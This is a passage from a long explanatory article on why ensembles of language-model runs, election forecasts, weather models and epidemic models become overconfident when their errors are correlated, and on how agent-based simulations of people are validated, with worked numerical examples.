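| Giving each agent its own method of breaking down the problem | Wider | Down 10% | Down 4.6%, but not significant after correction for multiple tests |
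| Three rounds of debate within teams of five runs of one model | 93% narrower | Down 1% | Down 0.8% |
| Mixing five models of similar accuracy | Not reported | Not reported | Down 6.6% from the average of their own teams |

**Temperature** controls how often the software picks less likely words. Raising it made the Fermi answers look more diverse, but their average was about as wrong as before. A higher temperature can help when the random part of the error is large. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), combining eight runs raised a judge's accuracy by 4.6 points at temperature 0 and by 9.8 points at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the runs are nearly identical, so averaging them changes little.

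Changing a model's temperature changes the probability a simulation produces, even when nothing about the customers has changed. Suppose the shop's model outputs the single word "buy" or "no", and "buy" has a 73% probability at temperature 1. The same model would output "buy" in 88% of runs at temperature 0.5 and in 62% at temperature 2.

**Personas** did not improve accuracy in the largest test of them. *Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) had GPT-4o play 2,368 economic experts and forecast inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area, over 50 rounds of a real survey of professional forecasters. The median errors with and without personas differed by 0.01 percentage points (p = 0.31). The personas' forecasts also varied little. For current-year inflation, their standard deviation was 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.16 among the human experts. The paper notes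 that in an earlier study of the equivalent US survey, which modelled personas on the actual participants, removing the personas reduced accuracy.

Varying the wording of prompts works better when each prompt sets a different task. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that twelve prompts that each checked a different aspect of a proof beat the best single prompt repeated twelve times. But in *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of contest mathematics, repeated runs of one model already had almost uncorrelated errors, and more varied prompts lowered the score. When there is so little correlation to reduce, varying the wording has little benefit, and a worse prompt makes the results less accurate.

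**Mixing providers** reduces shared error, but usually by less than buyers might hope. Suppose the shop divides its 1,000 runs among three models that are each typically 15 points off. If their errors were independent, the average would typically be 8.7 points off. With a correlation of 0.65, as in the Fermi study's more robust measures, it would be 13.1 points off. A weak model can also add more error than its independence removes. Fortuna and Bertalanič scored 4,928 mixtures, and none was significantly better than a team using only the most accurate model.

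Knowing which companies made two models is an unreliable guide to how similar their errors are. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that the errors of a judge from Google's Gemma family and a large judge from Alibaba's Qwen family were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that mixing families did not consistently make errors more diverse.

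**Choosing models for independence** relies on their measured errors instead. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors are independent, the best team consists of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, they build the team by repeatedly adding the model whose answers give the most new information about the correct answers. On two sets of exam questions and one set of film reviews, this method did better than picking the most accurate models.

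The same approach seems to work for forecasts. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company Mantic tried all 101 permitted ways of drawing five forecasts from five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team took two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok was the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. The researchers chose and scored the teams on the same questions and give no confidence intervals, so the gain on new questions could be smaller.

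In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) used 160 older questions to fit a simple statistical formula with a weight for each of 15 models, then tested it on 94 new questions whose answers became known after all the models' training data ended. The plain average of the models had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The weighted forecast scored 0.241. Some of that improvement may come from less extreme probabilities, but not all of it, because the weighted forecast also gave a true statement a higher probability than a false one 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain average. Models with more independent errors tended to get larger weights (a correlation of 0.48, just short of significance with 15 models), and accuracy made almost no difference to the weights.

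Choosing or weighting models this way requires past cases with known outcomes, preferably newer than the models' training data. On Douven's original set of 208 questions, many of them old enough that the answers could have been in the training data, the average of five small models had a Brier score 36% worse than that of ten large commercial ones. On the 94 newer questions, it was 9% worse.

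## What did election, weather and epidemic forecasters learn about ensembles?

Forecasters of elections, weather and epidemics have dealt with shared errors for years and can compare their forecasts with real outcomes. They combine many runs or models into one forecast, called an ensemble. In all three fields, ensembles have often been too confident because their members tended to be wrong together. Weather forecasters can correct much of this because they can check their forecasts against outcomes every day.

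### How a simulated election produces a probability

An election forecast usually starts from an average of the polls in each state, which gives an expected lead for one candidate. A computer then simulates the election many times, each time adding random polling errors to the expected leads and giving each seat to whoever is ahead. A party's probability of winning is the share of simulations in which it wins a majority. Focaldata, a polling company, ran 50,000 such simulations for *US midterm elections 2026* (2026), with some errors affecting single races and others affecting the whole country.

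The nationwide error usually matters most. Suppose each simulated voter independently chooses candidate A with probability 52%. With 1,000 voters, A's vote share has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points across runs, and A wins about 90% of the runs. With a million voters, the standard deviation is only 0.05 points, and A wins practically every run.

Now suppose the 52% comes from polls that may all be wrong in the same direction. Each run draws one error from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points and applies it to every voter. In one run every voter might have a 55% chance of choosing A, and in the next 49%. In a large electorate, A loses whenever the error is below −2 points, which happens in 31% of runs.

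| Simulated voters | A wins, no shared error | A wins, shared error of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 68% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 69% |

With the shared error, the probability levels off at 69%, and only better information about the polls could change it.

Pollsters usually measure errors on the lead, the gap between the two candidates, and all the polling errors below are measured that way. In a two-candidate race, a 4-point error on one candidate's share is an 8-point error on the lead.

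### The same polls gave 71% and 99% in 2016

Before the 2016 US presidential election, forecasters using largely the same polls put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning anywhere from 71% to over 99%. Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues (2023) reviewed the polls for the American Association for Public Opinion Research in *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*. National polls had Clinton ahead by about 3 points, close to the 2 points by which she won the popular vote. But polls also had her narrowly ahead in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, and Donald Trump won all three states and the presidency.

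One of the most confident forecasts came from Sam Wang, a neuroscientist who ran the Princeton Election Consortium. *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* (Wang, 2016), published two days before the vote, explains how the site arrived at a 98% to 99% probability of a Clinton win. Wang first combined the state polls into a single number, which was how far they would all have to shift in the same direction to produce a tie. Clinton led by 2.6 points on this measure. Wang then assumed a size for the error that all the polls might share and calculated how often such an error would wipe out the lead.

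Wang used a curve with somewhat more extreme errors than a bell curve (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom). Different assumptions about the shared error then give these probabilities for the same lead:

| Assumed size of the shared error | Clinton's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 99% |
| 1.1 points | 95% |
| 2 points | 86% |
| 4 points | 72% |
| 5 points | 68% |

Wang had assumed less than 1 point. The rival site FiveThirtyEight had assumed the equivalent of about 4 points, on a very similar lead, according to a post-mortem by the Princeton Election Consortium (2016). With 4 points, Wang's formula gives 72%, close to FiveThirtyEight's final forecast of about 70%. This assumption alone can therefore explain nearly all of the gap between the two sites. It may not be the whole explanation, because FiveThirtyEight's model was much more complicated and the 4-point figure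 is Wang's interpretation of it.

The morning after the election, Wang (2016) wrote in *Looking ahead* that the assumed error had been too small by a factor of five. A later post by the Princeton Election Consortium gives the election-eve forecast as 93% on a lead of 1.1 points, which conflicts with the figures from the time. But it identifies the same mistake and calculates that a shared error of 2 points would have lowered the 93% to 68%.

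There was some evidence for the assumption. Wang had looked at the previous six presidential elections, in which the polls' overall bias averaged only 0.6 points, and thought a 5-point error against the leader was unprecedented. But six elections are very few for judging how large a rare error can be.

Forecasters can also let errors in particular states move together. Suppose a candidate is behind in three states, has a 20% chance in each and needs all three. The chance of winning all three is 0.8% if the errors are independent and 20% if they always move together. FiveThirtyEight included links between similar states, and Simply Statistics' *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (2016) also credits FiveThirtyEight's better forecast to including an overall bias that could affect every state. In a comment on Princeton Election Consortium's *Politics & Polls #20*, Wang argued that the main problem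 was the error across all the polls, not the omission of regional links. This is plausible for the national result, since a large enough nationwide error would move all three states in the example together even without regional links.

The statistician Andrew Gelman and a colleague included the links between states in their model, but their forecast was still overconfident. They had also used early-voting figures and treated the errors in those figures as independent. In *Election forecasting updating error*, Gelman (2016) explains that this pushed their forecast close to 100%. The polls and the early votes both favoured Clinton, and their agreement gave the two forecasters "a false feeling of near-certainty".

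More polls would not have prevented any of this. *Poll aggregation in the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Linzer, 2016) counts 1,400 public state polls, enough to make the sampling error very small in most closely contested states. But many of these polls had the same faults. Kennedy and colleagues found that people with degrees were more likely both to answer surveys and to support Clinton, and that many state polls did not adjust for this. Some voters also decided too late for the polls to catch. About 13% of Wisconsin voters decided in the final week, and they favoured Trump by nearly 30 points, which would shift the lead almost 4 points towards him compared with an even split.

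Anyone with the individual runs can check before the election whether a simulation links the states' results sensibly. *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020) did this for FiveThirtyEight's 2020 forecast. Across the runs, Trump's vote shares in Pennsylvania and New Jersey had a correlation of only 0.43. If Trump did 10 points better than expected in New Jersey, his expected share in neighbouring Pennsylvania would therefore rise by only about 4 points. According to the post, a result so unusual in New Jersey should have made Trump the clear favourite in Pennsylvania.

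### The 2026 midterms

In November 2026, the Democrats needed 51 Senate seats for a majority, four more than they held. Forecasters again disagreed. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) lists most of the final probabilities in this table. G. Elliott Morris runs FiftyPlusOne, one of the forecasts.

| Forecast | Chance of a Democratic Senate majority |
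|---|---|
| Silver Bulletin (model) | 82% |
| FiftyPlusOne (model) | 79% |
| Polymarket (betting market) | 76% |
| Kalshi (betting market) | 75.5% |
| Focaldata (model) | 67% |
| The Economist (model) | About 50% |

Three days before the vote, Tully (2026) reported in *New from top data scientist's (non-AI) Senate model* that a model by Thomas Miller of Northwestern University gave the Democrats about an 83% chance of taking the Senate from the Republicans.

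Five days before the election, *Democrats lead in 7 GOP-held Senate seats* (Morris and Marriner, 2026) reported Democratic leads in seven Republican-held seats, six of them by less than 4 points. If the polls were exactly right, the Democrats would hold 54 seats. On election day, Morris calculated that the Democrats would also hold 54 if polling errors matched those of the previous two midterms, but 50 if they matched those of recent presidential years (Political Wire, *The Final Forecasts*, 2026). Control of the Senate could therefore depend on the direction of an error shared across the polls.

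The Democrats won 56 seats. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, found that they beat their polls by an average of 3.5 points across the offices on the ballot, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. In the Senate, they beat their polls in 18 of 22 races. If the polls in each race had been equally likely to miss in either direction, independently of the other races, the Democrats would beat their polls in at least 18 races about once in 460 elections.

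The six races that the Cook Political Report, a newsletter that rates races, had called toss-ups show how much the correlation between errors matters. Focaldata gave the Democrats a 75% chance in Maine, 62% in Texas and Ohio, and between 38% and 45% in Kansas, Iowa and Alaska. Their chance of winning all six would be only about 2% if the errors were independent, but 38%, the lowest of the six figures, if the errors always moved together. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that the Democrats won all six. Among the polls it compares, every miss of more than 5 points had understated the Democrats.

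Correcting the 2026 polls for their recent bias would have made the forecast worse. Polls had underestimated the Republicans in 2016, 2020 and 2024, and Focaldata believed this was a pattern, because Republicans who distrust institutions rarely answer surveys. *US midterms 2026* (Fisher, 2026) reports that the 2020 polls put the Democrats about 7 points ahead in the national House vote, which they won by 3. But in 2026, the polls put them about 9 points ahead, and Morris projected that they would win by about 14.

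Morris attributes most of the 2026 miss to pollsters' assumptions about who would vote, especially assumptions that relied heavily on whether people had voted before. In Morris's own September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured the Democrats by 15 points, close to the projected result. Other causes are still possible, such as Trump voters who switched to the Democrats and did not answer surveys. But Morris's explanation suggests that the error polls share can differ in cause as well as direction from one election to the next. Forecasters can estimate the typical size of such an error from past elections, but they can't reliably subtract it in advance.

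### Why one election says little about calibration

Morris ranked the forecasters by their Brier scores for control of the Senate. Silver Bulletin came first with 0.032, and the Economist's forecast scored about 0.23. These scores depend on a single event, so when the Democrats won, the best score went to whoever had given them the highest probability. Someone who had said 99% without looking at any polls would have beaten every forecaster in the table.

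Suppose the Democrats' true chance was 67%. A forecaster who said 67% would have a better expected Brier score than one who said 82%, but would score worse two times out of three. The difference between their scores would average 0.0225 per election, with a standard deviation of 0.14. With a Senate election every two years, it would take about 160 elections, or more than three centuries, for the average difference to reach twice its standard error.

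Scoring forecasts of the same event on many dates still tests them against only one outcome. FiftyPlusOne's forecast of Senate control scored better than Kalshi's on all 95 days from August to election day. It gave the Democrats a higher chance than Kalshi did every day, so the same election result decided all 95 comparisons.

Individual races provide more outcomes, but these are not independent either. In *Comparing election outcomes to our forecast and to the previous election*, Gelman and Morris (2020) checked whether each state's result fell inside their 95% forecast interval. Most did, but they call this luck. If Joe Biden had done slightly better, all 50 results would have been inside, and if he had done slightly worse, many would have been outside.

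The same caution applies to *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026), in which the forecasting company Good Judgment scored its own forecasters on 16 races. Their average Brier score was 0.086, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket. They had given the Democrats higher chances than Polymarket did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and those four races alone produce a gap of 0.012. The polls understated Democratic support almost everywhere that year, so anyone who leaned towards the Democrats would have scored better in several races at once.

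The New York Times also compared models with markets, and found that the markets did no better for most of the campaign but did better close to election day, when the polls were out of date (quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?*, 2026). The analysis covered only individual races, as Morris (2026) points out in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*. Because it covers a single year, it too can't show whether the markets or the models would do better in a year when the polls erred in the opposite direction.

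A longer record helps more. *ElectIt* (Ebanks, Katz and King, 2026) uses every congressional election since 1946 and tests its model by forecasting each election from earlier ones. It notes that a forecaster who is never wrong gave probabilities that were too cautious.

### How weather forecasters find and correct false confidence

A weather model starts from measurements of the atmosphere and calculates how it will change. The measurements have gaps and errors, and small differences at the start can grow large within days. Forecasting centres therefore run the model many times, often about 50, from slightly different starting conditions that all fit the measurements. Many centres also randomly vary the model's calculations.

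These runs share most of the same equations, so they may all predict temperatures that are too high or a storm that arrives too late. Some forecasters therefore combine models from several centres. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, note that weather and climate forecasters include models built by different methods because these fail in different ways.

Weather ensembles have often been underdispersed, meaning that their runs differ less from each other than from the actual weather. A **rank histogram** shows this. Suppose that nine runs each forecast tomorrow's temperature. Sorted from coldest to warmest, they leave ten slots for the real temperature: below all nine, between two neighbours, or above all nine. If the real temperature behaves like one more run, it is equally likely to land in each slot. Over 300 days, it should land in each slot about 30 times, which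 makes about 60 for the two outer slots together.

If the real errors are twice as large as the spread of the runs, the temperature falls outside all nine runs on about 143 of the 300 days, and the histogram is high at both ends and low in the middle. A slope to one side would mean that the runs are usually too warm or too cold, and a hump in the middle would mean that they are spread too widely. A flat histogram is necessary for a good ensemble but not sufficient, because runs that are too warm in summer and too cold in winter can also produce one over the year.

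Forecasters also compare **spread with error**. Over many days, the runs should typically differ from their average by about as much as that average differs from the real temperature. If the runs typically differ from their average by 1 °C while the average misses by 2 °C, the ensemble is about half as wide as it should be. Forecasters can also check whether the average misses by more on days when the runs disagree more. If it does, the spread contains useful information even though it is too small.

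A regression can then correct both the bias and the spread. For temperature, forecasters often replace the raw runs with a bell curve:

mean = a + b·m  and  variance = c + d·s²

Here m is the average of the runs and s² is their variance. Forecasters choose the values of a, b, c and d that would have given the best scores on recent pairs of forecasts and observations. a and b correct the average, c adds the same amount of uncertainty to every forecast to cover what the runs miss, and d controls how much the forecast widens when the runs disagree. Meteorologists call this method ensemble model output statistics.

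Suppose the runs are on average 1 °C too warm, and fitting gives a = −1, b = 1, c = 2 and d = 2. If today's runs average 20 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, a bell curve with that mean and spread gives a 2% chance of exceeding 22 °C. The corrected curve has a mean of 19 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, which raises the chance to 7%. If the runs had a standard deviation of 2 °C, the corrected curve's standard deviation would be 3.2 °C.

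The correction works because a weather station provides a new outcome every day. A few weeks of outcomes are enough for a rough fit of the four numbers, and forecasters can refit them when the season changes. Neighbouring stations and consecutive days often share the same weather, so their outcomes aren't fully independent, but the weather changes often enough for evidence to build up quickly.

Election forecasters have far fewer outcomes to learn from. There were 15 national US elections from 1998 to 2026, fewer outcomes than one weather station provides in three weeks. Even if the polling errors in those elections were independent and followed a bell curve, they would give the typical size of the shared error only to within about 18%. If the estimate is 4 points and a candidate leads by 2.6 points, that uncertainty alone means the candidate's chance of winning could be anywhere from 71%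 to 79%. Fitting a separate correction for midterms, or for years with an unpopular president, would leave only a few elections for estimating each correction.

### What 28 epidemic models added together

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined forecasts from many research groups into an ensemble. Dudley and Eisenberg analysed how much this helped from April 2020 to November 2021, when 28 models contributed. Their baseline was a forecast that the latest observed number would stay the same. The median model's average error was 13% smaller than the baseline's, and the ensemble's was 34% smaller. But the ensemble was barely better than the best single model, whose error was 33% smaller than the baseline's.

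Dudley and Eisenberg calculate that 28 unbiased models with independent errors, each only 5% better than the baseline, would together have been 97% better. That figure is too high because they divide the models' average error by 28, but averaging 28 independent errors divides their typical size only by the square root of 28, about 5.3. The correct figure is about 82%, which is still much more than 34%, so their main point holds.

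The models' errors were far from independent, with an average correlation of about 0.60 between pairs in a subset of the models that forecast case numbers. By the formula for effective sample size, 28 models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. If each model is 13% better than the baseline, the formula for the variance of an average gives an ensemble that is about 32% better, close to the actual 34%. The match may be partly luck, because the accuracy figures come from forecasts of deaths rather than cases, and the formula assumes unbiased models of equal quality.

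The models came from many teams, but when Dudley and Eisenberg sorted them into four groups, the average correlation within a group was 0.91. Most teams used the same counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and chose from a small number of modelling methods, including agent-based models. They also blame the way forecasters choose and reward models. Each team tries to make its own model as accurate as possible, which leads the teams towards similar solutions.

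The ensemble was still useful because it matched the best model, and nobody knew in advance which model that would be. Ensembles don't always do this well. The equivalent ensemble for influenza came second in 2021 and fifth of 17 in 2022. Dudley and Eisenberg suggest grouping similar models and averaging within each group before combining the groups, so that ten near-copies don't outweigh one model that works differently. They also propose that forecasting projects publish the correlations between models' errors and how much each model improves the ensemble.

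### Which methods work for simulated people

A company that simulates customers can add a shared error to its model, as election forecasters do. Suppose the company wants to know whether at least 700 of 1,000 customers will accept an offer, and its model gives each customer a 73% chance of accepting. If the customers decide independently, the probability is about 98%. If the model is also typically 15 points off, the company should start each run by drawing one random error of that typical size and applying it to all 1,000 customers. This lowers the probability to about 58%.

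The company can also check whether results for different groups rise and fall together across its runs, as the critics of FiveThirtyEight's forecast did. If sales to students and to young office workers are unrelated across the runs, the simulation probably leaves out things that would affect both groups, such as a bad review. Neither step requires a long record of outcomes, but the company does need one to choose an error of 15 points rather than 5. Without that record, it can show how the probability changes with the assumed error, as in the table for Clinton's lead. Assuming an error of 5 points instead of 15 would raise the shop's probability from 58% to 72%.

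Statistical correction of the kind that weather forecasters use needs many outcomes. A retailer that tests hundreds of offers a year could fit a similar regression and check it on later offers. A company that launches one product every two years has too few outcomes to do this, as election forecasters do. Simulating more customers doesn't solve the problem, and neither does observing more real customers if the same advertising campaign or recession affects them all.

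Even a short record can reveal severe overconfidence. Suppose the company makes 19 runs of the first month's sales for each of ten unrelated products. If the simulation is good, real sales should fall outside the range of all 19 runs, a miss, for about one product in ten. If it misses on six of the ten, the spread or the average of the runs is almost certainly wrong, because a good simulation would miss on six or more only about once in 7,000 such tests. Having no misses would be much weaker evidence that the simulation is good, because one that misses twice as often as it should would still have none 11% of the time.

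A track record of past forecasts becomes less useful when the model changes. When a weather centre changes a physical model, it can run the new version on past dates and compare the results with what happened. A company that switches to a new language model may have to wait for new outcomes, because the model's training data may include the old ones. By the time the company has enough new outcomes, the supplier may have replaced the model again.

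## How is an agent-based model of people validated?

A company with few past outcomes can't check its probabilities directly, but it can test the simulation that produces them. Builders of agent-based models have faced the same shortage of outcomes for decades, because a model of a city or an economy can often be compared with only one real history.

### Checking the code and checking the model

Verification checks that a program does what its authors intended, while validation checks that the model resembles the world. Under the shop's earlier rule, a customer buys each week with probability 0.10, plus 0.05 for each friend who owns the product. A programmer can set the friends' influence to zero and calculate by hand that 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of the customers should have bought after ten weeks. If the program gives 80% instead, it has a bug. Even if it passes this check, real customers may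 behave quite differently.

Modellers have often neglected verification. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, write that researchers could almost never replicate published agent-based models, and that some findings turned out to be the result of software bugs. CovidSim, the Imperial College London epidemic model that influenced British policy in March 2020, grew out of older code for pandemic influenza. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (2020) quotes Neil Ferguson, who led the Imperial report, describing the code as "all in my head, completely undocumented". Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, reproduced the report's results exactly with the original program in a cloud environment,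 but not on a Linux machine.

Modellers can test validity in several ways, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Test | What the shop would do | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible look | Ask staff whether the simulated customers seem realistic | People can find a wrong model convincing |
| Realistic inputs | Take ages, incomes and friendships from real data | The rules for how customers decide |
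| Reproduction of known data | Adjust the rules until simulated sales match last year's | Other rules may match equally well |
| Several patterns at once | Match weekly sales, differences between towns and how often friends buy together, all with the same settings | The patterns may be closely related |
| Prediction of new data | Freeze the model, forecast the next product's sales and compare | Conditions may change again |

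Ecologists developed the method of matching several patterns at once and call it pattern-oriented modelling. If a wrong model has a one-in-five chance of matching any given pattern, it will match four unrelated patterns only about once in 600 tries. But weekly and monthly sales are almost the same pattern, so matching both adds very little evidence. Predictions also stop being a test on new data if the modeller sees a bad forecast, changes the rules and tries again on the same data, because those data have become part of the fitting.

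How accurate a model has to be depends on its use. A simulation that correctly ranks two offers may be good enough for choosing between them, even if it estimates a 73% chance of a sale when the true chance is 50%.

### Why a good fit proves little

Suppose that 10% of the shop's customers buy a new product in its first week and 48% own it after four weeks. In a copying model, each customer who doesn't own the product has a 10% chance of buying it each week, plus 3 percentage points for every 10% of customers who already own it. In an advertising model, customers ignore each other, but a growing campaign raises their weekly chance from 10% to 13%, then to 16.5% and 20.4%. Both models give the same sales curve, so we can't use sales data to choose between them.

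Suppose the shop gives the product to 20% of its customers before the launch. The copying model predicts that another 50% will buy it within four weeks, slightly more than the 48% without the giveaway. The advertising model predicts only 38%, because a fifth of the potential buyers already have one. The models fit the past equally well but make opposite predictions about whether the giveaway would raise sales.

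As Larooij and Törnberg point out, an agent-based model can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a pattern, but not that it is the real cause. In the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, neighbourhoods become segregated because of individuals' preferences about living near the other group. Discriminatory lending, which the model leaves out, can also segregate a city.

### Approximate Bayesian computation

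A modeller should therefore look for all the settings that fit, and not stop at the first. For many statistical models, a formula gives the probability of the data under each setting. Agent-based models rarely have such a formula, but a computer can run them many times. Approximate Bayesian computation replaces the formula with simulation:

1. Choose a plausible range for each unknown number, and how likely each value is before seeing the data (the prior).
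2. Draw one value at random for each number.
3. Run the simulation with those values.
4. Compare a few summaries of the run, such as total sales, with the same summaries of the real data.
5. Keep the values if the difference is within a chosen tolerance, and discard them otherwise.
6. Repeat until there are enough kept values, often thousands.

The kept values approximate the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each setting is given the data and the prior. If the shop fits the copying model only to the 48% who own the product after four weeks, it will keep settings as different as these:

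| Starting weekly chance (also first-week sales) | Copying effect per 10% of owners | Own it after four weeks | Forecast sales with the giveaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.1% | None | 48% | 38% |
| 10% | 3 points | 48% | 50% |
| 6.7% | 6 points | 48% | 65% |

A forecast that uses all the kept settings reflects the uncertainty much better than one that uses a single setting. Adding first-week sales of 10% as a second summary would leave only settings close to the middle row. It would not rule out the advertising model, because the method only compares settings of models that someone has written down.

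The method also discards most of its runs. If ten unknown numbers must each fall in the right fifth of their range, only about one draw in ten million is kept. A looser tolerance keeps more runs, including some that fit the data less well.

### History matching

History matching looks for settings to rule out. The modeller first runs the simulation at perhaps a few hundred settings and fits an emulator, a fast statistical approximation that predicts the output at settings nobody has run and gives its own margin of error. The computer then calculates an implausibility score for a very large number of settings:

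I = |observed value − emulator's prediction| / √(V_obs + V_em + V_model)

The three variances describe the measurement error, the emulator's error (including the random variation between runs) and the model error. Modellers usually discard settings with a score above 3, because at least 95% of any distribution with a single peak lies within three standard deviations of its mean. They then run the simulation again in the remaining region, which makes the emulator more accurate there, and repeat the process.

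Suppose the measurement error and the emulator's error are each typically 1 point, and the model error is typically 4 points. A setting that predicts 58% ownership, where the shop observed 48%, has a score of 10/√18, or 2.4, so the modeller keeps it. If the modeller assumes the model is perfect, the score rises to 10/√2, or 7.1, and the modeller discards a setting that may be right.

Approximate Bayesian computation gives a probability distribution over the model's settings, while history matching gives only a list of the settings that remain possible. If the list is empty, the model can't reproduce the data, even with the error the modeller allowed for.

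### The term for model error

In 2001, the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed including the model error in the fitting itself. In simplified form, their equation is:

z(x) = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here z(x) is the real outcome observed under conditions x, such as a certain price in a certain town. η(x, θ) is the simulator's output with the best values θ for its unknown parameters. The discrepancy, δ(x), is the error that remains with those values, and ε is the noise in the observation. Because δ depends on x, the simulator's output can be too high in one town and too low in another. Kennedy and O'Hagan estimated θ and δ together, assuming that similar conditions have similar discrepancies.

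If a modeller leaves out the discrepancy δ, θ and the noise ε have to account for the whole mismatch between model and data. The fitted θ then shifts to compensate for what the model lacks, and its apparent uncertainty keeps shrinking as data accumulate. Suppose a forecast for a new town has a typical error of 2 points from uncertainty about θ, 1 from noise and 4 from the discrepancy. A correct 95% interval is ±9.0 points. Without δ, the interval is only ±4.4 points and contains the outcome 66% of the time. With enough data to make θ practically certain, the interval shrinks to ±2.0 points and contains the outcome 37% of the time.

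Including δ is hard. If sales are 5 points above the simulation in every town, the modeller can't tell from the data alone whether θ is wrong or δ is 5. That takes outside knowledge, such as a separate measurement of how much customers copy each other. An estimate of δ from one kind of product may also be quite wrong for another.

### CovidSim: a wide range that still missed

CovidSim simulates individual people who meet at home, at school or university, and at work. It has 940 inputs. With advice from the Imperial team, Edeling and colleagues varied 60 of them and kept the 19 that seemed to matter most. They then gave each of the 19 a plausible range and ran the model 3,000 times for each of two policy scenarios.

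In the stricter scenario, schools closed and general social distancing began whenever there were more than 60 new intensive-care cases in a week, and both ended when the number fell below 15. The Imperial report had predicted 8,700 deaths, and the updated code predicted 9,500. When the inputs were varied, the average prediction was nearly twice the report's figure, and a few unlikely results were five to six times that figure. The inputs typically varied by about 20% of their average, but predicted deaths varied by 61% of theirs. Three inputs accounted for about half of this variation: how well social distancing worked, how quickly people with symptoms isolated, and how long infected people took to become infectious.

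Even this wide range did not include the actual number of UK deaths, which was well above the results for the stricter scenario. A second scenario, with a more infectious virus and looser restrictions, came closer but still matched the data poorly. In both, the simulated epidemic started growing too late. The model also did not explicitly include spread within hospitals and care homes, which was a significant part of the UK epidemic, and no choice of values for the 19 inputs could add it.

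Rerunning the program with new random numbers would have revealed even less. When Edeling and colleagues varied only the random seeds, the number of deaths changed far less than when they varied the inputs. They suggest that the large number of infections may have averaged out the effects of chance.

The Imperial team did not claim that its settings would match deaths in the following months. Its main advice, to combine several measures, could be right even if the predicted death counts were wrong. The uncertainty analysis did not test that advice.

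### An economic model that matched standard forecasts

A harder test is to compare a model's forecasts with those of simpler methods, on data not used for fitting. Sebastian Poledna and colleagues did this in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023). They used national accounts and other official statistics to build a model of the Austrian economy with millions of simulated households and firms, then used the model to forecast growth, inflation and other national figures.

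The forecasts were competitive with those of two standard kinds of model: a vector autoregression, which extrapolates from how several economic series have moved together, and a DSGE model, which derives the economy's path from the decisions of households and firms that plan ahead. Researchers at the Bank of Canada later built a similar agent-based model, CANVAS, and tested it against the same kinds of benchmark.

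This is much better evidence than a good fit to old data, but it doesn't show that the simulated firms behave like real ones. The simulated firms form their expectations with a simple statistical rule fitted to past national data, so some of the accuracy may come from that rule rather than from the interactions between agents. As with election results, the outcomes are also not independent, because ten years contain only three non-overlapping three-year periods and a single recession affects growth, investment and employment at once.

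### Language models in place of hand-written rules

Critics have long complained that the rules in agent-based models are too simple, or that modellers invent them. Supporters of language-model agents hope to avoid this problem. According to *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026), hand-written rules can capture aggregate patterns but are poor at capturing how individuals respond to context, and language models may do better because they are trained on huge amounts of human text. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, agree that researchers no longer have to write rules for how an agent decides to cooperate or what it remembers.

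In *SocioVerse2* (2026), language-model agents reproduced the group behaviour of classic agent-based models in most tasks. They did less well on tasks that needed exact numbers, such as the gaps between cars in a traffic simulation.

But replacing hand-written rules with a language model doesn't necessarily reduce the number of assumptions in a simulation. Many assumptions are now in the model's training and the wording of the prompts, where they are harder to see and adjust. With hand-written rules, a modeller can vary a copying effect from 0 to 6 points and see which values fit, but a language model has no single number that sets how much its agents copy each other.

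Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact to imitate human social behaviour. In 22 of them, the main evidence was subjective, such as raters finding the agents believable, and 15 had only subjective evidence. Some studies used a language model to judge the agents, which is circular if the judge and the agents have the same faults. About half of the studies made some objective comparison with outside data, an improvement on older agent-based models, but the comparison often had little to do with the purpose of the simulation. For example, checking that simulated posts are written in a realistic style does little to validate a study of how a social media algorithm affects what people share.

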